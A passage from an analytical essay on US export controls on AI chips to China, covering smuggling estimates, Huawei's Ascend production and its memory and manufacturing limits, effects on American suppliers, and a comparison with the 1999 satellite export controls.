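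Another SemiAnalysis report, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 in a server, that would be more than 1.1 million H100s, well above ChinaTalk's and Epoch's median estimates for smuggling. The figure may include many chips that arrived in 2026.

### How much the controls have taken away

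Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. If China had kept a 20% share of the world's AI computing power, it would have had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly twice the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside the country. Rented chips bring the total to 2.8 million, closing more than half of the gap.

This comparison is crude. Nvidia's revenue included gaming cards, and China's share would probably have fallen anyway as American spending on data centres soared. McGuire says American cloud companies invest seven times as much as their Chinese competitors, mainly because the Chinese companies can't get enough chips. But the American companies also have more income to justify the investment. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even so, the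 controls seem to have limited the chips in China much more than they have limited the computing power Chinese companies can use.

The November 2026 rule on remote access therefore threatens China's largest source of computing power. Its early effects on suppliers look considerable. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects. BIS also added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

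### What Chinese chipmakers produce

Huawei's chips provide about 78% of the domestic computing power in ChinaTalk's table. Alibaba is probably second, with an estimated 470,000 chips that together have the computing power of only about 70,500 H100s. In early 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on rated performance, because official Nvidia sales had paused. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

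Much of this output appears to use dies made by TSMC rather than by Chinese chipmakers. The 600,000 910B and 650,000 910C processors that ChinaTalk counts would need about 1.9 million dies, and TSMC apparently made at least that many for Huawei's intermediaries.

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). The 2026 processors would have as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, close to the total for the Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved for China by May. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, more than all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2025. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% using Epoch's highest estimate for Huawei and lowest for Nvidia.

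Memory determines how many processors Huawei can finish. The table gives Epoch's median estimates for 2026.

| Processor | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the 2024 controls or smuggled since | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

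A third of these processors depend on foreign HBM. They account for about 40% of the computing power because the 910C is more powerful than the 950 series. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and Huawei will then have to rely on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle. The slower memory limits the 950PR mainly to processing users' prompts, because generating an answer requires the chip to read from memory constantly.

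The manufacturing process is the other limit. SMIC has no EUV machines, and its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. Huawei also made the two dies in the 950 much smaller than those in the 910C, probably because larger dies are more likely to contain defects. As a result, the 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

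Weak software widens the gap. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend processors but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek still served most of its users' requests on Western hardware.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch thinks Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. That would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's output, or about 3% by memory bandwidth, which is a better measure for running finished models.

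Forecasts of Huawei's output have been too low before. In December 2025, McGuire used 800,000 processors as an aggressive assumption for that year's output, double the highest public estimate. The Commerce Department had claimed 200,000. Epoch now treats 800,000 as its central estimate. Defenders of the controls had underestimated what Huawei could do with TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory, though the low forecasts may prove more accurate once those stocks run out.

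Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's is also the wrong test if the aim is to keep AI chips away from the Chinese military, because a weapons laboratory that needs 2,000 processors could get them from about 0.13% of Huawei's production in 2026.

### Did the controls create new producers?

One argument is that the controls strengthened China's chip industry. Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips, so Huawei had few demanding customers. When the controls took away the better product, those companies had to buy from Huawei and help fix its software. Their orders paid for factories, and the government had a stronger reason to subsidise them. In time China could make the chips without foreign help and export them to anyone, including countries the United States would refuse, so the chips would proliferate without being diverted.

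The Cipher Brief says the controls have bought the United States time but have also led to a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites the unexpected maturity of China's toolmakers and Huawei's plans for its own 7-nanometre factories in Shenzhen. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a Chinese state media report, Tao (2026) cites analysts who said tighter controls could limit China's access to advanced computing power but also speed the shift to Chinese chips.

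Defenders reply that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. King's College London describes the plan as backed by enormous state-guided investment. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, and SMIC was making some 7-nanometre chips before October 2022. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, so some of this followed earlier American measures, but the fund and the plan did not. The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing would probably protect its chipmakers even if American chips were on sale. Beijing's limits on the H20 and H200 support this prediction.

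Defenders also argue that controls on tools and memory hold down Chinese production. This limits how much Huawei gains from the controls on finished chips, which increase demand for its products. For now the supply limits matter more. Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, so losing Nvidia as a competitor doesn't allow it to ship more processors this year. The lack of competition may lead Huawei to invest more for later years, and it improves its software, because Chinese AI companies that can't get Nvidia chips have to find and report the faults in Huawei's. Epoch thinks this process is at an early stage.

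The argument that export controls create new producers is stronger for chipmaking tools. When an American company is barred from selling SMIC an etching machine, a Chinese toolmaker gains a customer that might never have tried its product. The same restriction can reduce China's chip output now and give the country a stronger tool industry in ten years.

### Comparisons that could settle it

One test would be to compare products under US export controls with similar uncontrolled ones, such as simple chips for cars and appliances. China subsidises both. If controls lead more Chinese companies to make the controlled products, Chinese output and investment should have accelerated more in those products after each rule. The comparison would have to allow for the worldwide AI boom, which would have drawn Chinese companies into AI chips anyway, and for the limits on chipmaking tools and memory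 chips.

Another test is whether Chinese companies stop ordering Huawei's Ascend processors when they can get Nvidia's. If they did, it would suggest that Huawei owes its market to the American controls. But Beijing's import limits have kept these companies from choosing freely since the summer of 2025.

Rhodium Group considers how much the argument would matter if it were true. Its scenarios compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers. In the tighter one, the United States stops H200 sales and enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be in 2030.

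| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter controls | 17 | 5 |

If the critics are entirely right, tighter controls would make Chinese production grow quickly, while looser ones would leave it growing slowly. The United States would then have five times as much computing power as China in 2030 under either policy. Before then, its lead would be larger under tighter controls: 12 times as much in 2027, compared with seven times under looser ones. If the controls have little effect on Chinese production, tightening them also gives the United States a larger lead in 2030.

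Critics can fairly object that the two fives are not equivalent. After a decade of tight controls, China would depend much more on chips that the United States can't withhold, and its production might still be growing quickly. The figures are also scenarios, not forecasts. Wessner (2026) takes a middle view in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, so the United States also has to invest in its own industry.

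### What American suppliers lost

The most detailed econometric evidence concerns American companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), used supply-chain data to compare American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export restrictions with similar companies, before and after the restrictions. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to the market, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell, and there was little sign that they had found replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries.

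Those losses are large, but they reflect what investors expected soon after each announcement, not whether controls slowed American research in the long run. Nvidia lost most of its Chinese sales and still grew enormously, because customers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than it could make. Companies that make chipmaking tools or simpler parts, with no such boom to make up for lost Chinese sales, may have suffered more.

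*The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026), a European Commission study, reports that American chip exports to China have fallen by 22–36% since 2020 and that suppliers in other countries filled the gap. China's share of the global semiconductor industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. Klement concludes that the bans failed and mainly moved American companies' profits abroad.

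The evidence does not support such a broad conclusion about AI chips. The market-share figures stop a little over a year after the first AI chip rule, and they cover the whole industry, which mostly makes unrestricted chips. American export statistics also leave out any Nvidia chip that went from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. The study better supports the claim that other countries take over sales of ordinary chips and tools when the United States acts alone.

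Fan, Handley and Limão reach a related result in an October 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that they combined American control lists and licensing data with a model of production and trade. In the model, coordinated controls reduce targeted countries' imports of controlled products substantially more than American controls alone. This supports the case for bringing in allies, but the model cannot show whether a particular rule would have worked better if Washington had waited for them.

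Surveys suggest that American companies also lose sales when licensing is slow. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports that 82% of US-China Business Council members with delayed licences said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council's survey of 175 companies, reported in *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls, study finds* (Seth, 2026), also pointed to lost sales and few signs of production returning to the United States, but it did not separate the effects of export controls from those of tariffs. The council's members want to sell to China, so their answers are not neutral. But if a rival really can supply the same item at once, refusing the licence takes revenue from an American company without keeping the item from the buyer.

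China has more to lose than the United States from a general breakdown in the chip trade. In October 2026 Epoch traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the two economies. It estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. This figure measures vulnerability to such shocks, not the effect of any control so far. The United States is vulnerable too. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China, and losing even a small input can stop a factory, as Nexperia's customers found.

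### The satellite controls of 1999

The chip controls are too recent to show their full effect on foreign producers, but an older American control, on satellites, has had time to do so. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after launch. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, advised China on launch failures, and members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. In June 1998 the House set up a committee to investigate. That autumn, before the committee reported, Congress passed a defence law that moved commercial satellites and their parts onto the munitions list from March 1999 and took away the president's power to move them back.

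From then on, a foreign satellite that contained controlled American parts also needed American permission, whoever was buying it. European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without those parts. The company now called Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites as free of them, and Chinese rockets launched several from 2005 onwards. In 2013 the company said that American suppliers had misclassified some components, which meant that controlled parts had reached Chinese launch sites in satellites that were meant to contain none.

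By most measures, American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market fell from around two-thirds or more in the late 1990s to half or less a decade later. Congress gave the decision on satellite export controls back to the president in 2013. In 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on exports to China.

The American industry blamed the controls for its lost market share, but there were other causes. Demand for communications satellites slumped after the telecoms crash of 2000, and European manufacturers had been merging and improving for years. The market is also so small, with about 20 large satellites ordered in a typical year, that losing three orders lowers a country's share by 15 percentage points. The satellites built without American parts are better evidence of the controls' effect than the market shares,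 because Thales Alenia probably would not have paid to replace proven components without the rule.

The satellite law's closest parallel with the AI chip controls is its treatment of friendly countries. It burdened buyers in Europe and Canada as well as China, much as the Diffusion Rule would have limited Poland and the November 2026 rule now requires licences for most sales to Singapore. Satellite buyers had alternatives, because European companies already made good satellites and their governments had not adopted the American rules. Nobody outside the United States yet sells an AI chip as good as Nvidia's in large numbers, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have joined many of the controls on chipmaking tools. A foreign chip designer would also find it much harder than a satellite maker to avoid American technology, because chip factories depend on it. But it took six years for the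 first of those European satellites to fly on a Chinese rocket, and the chip controls are only four years old.
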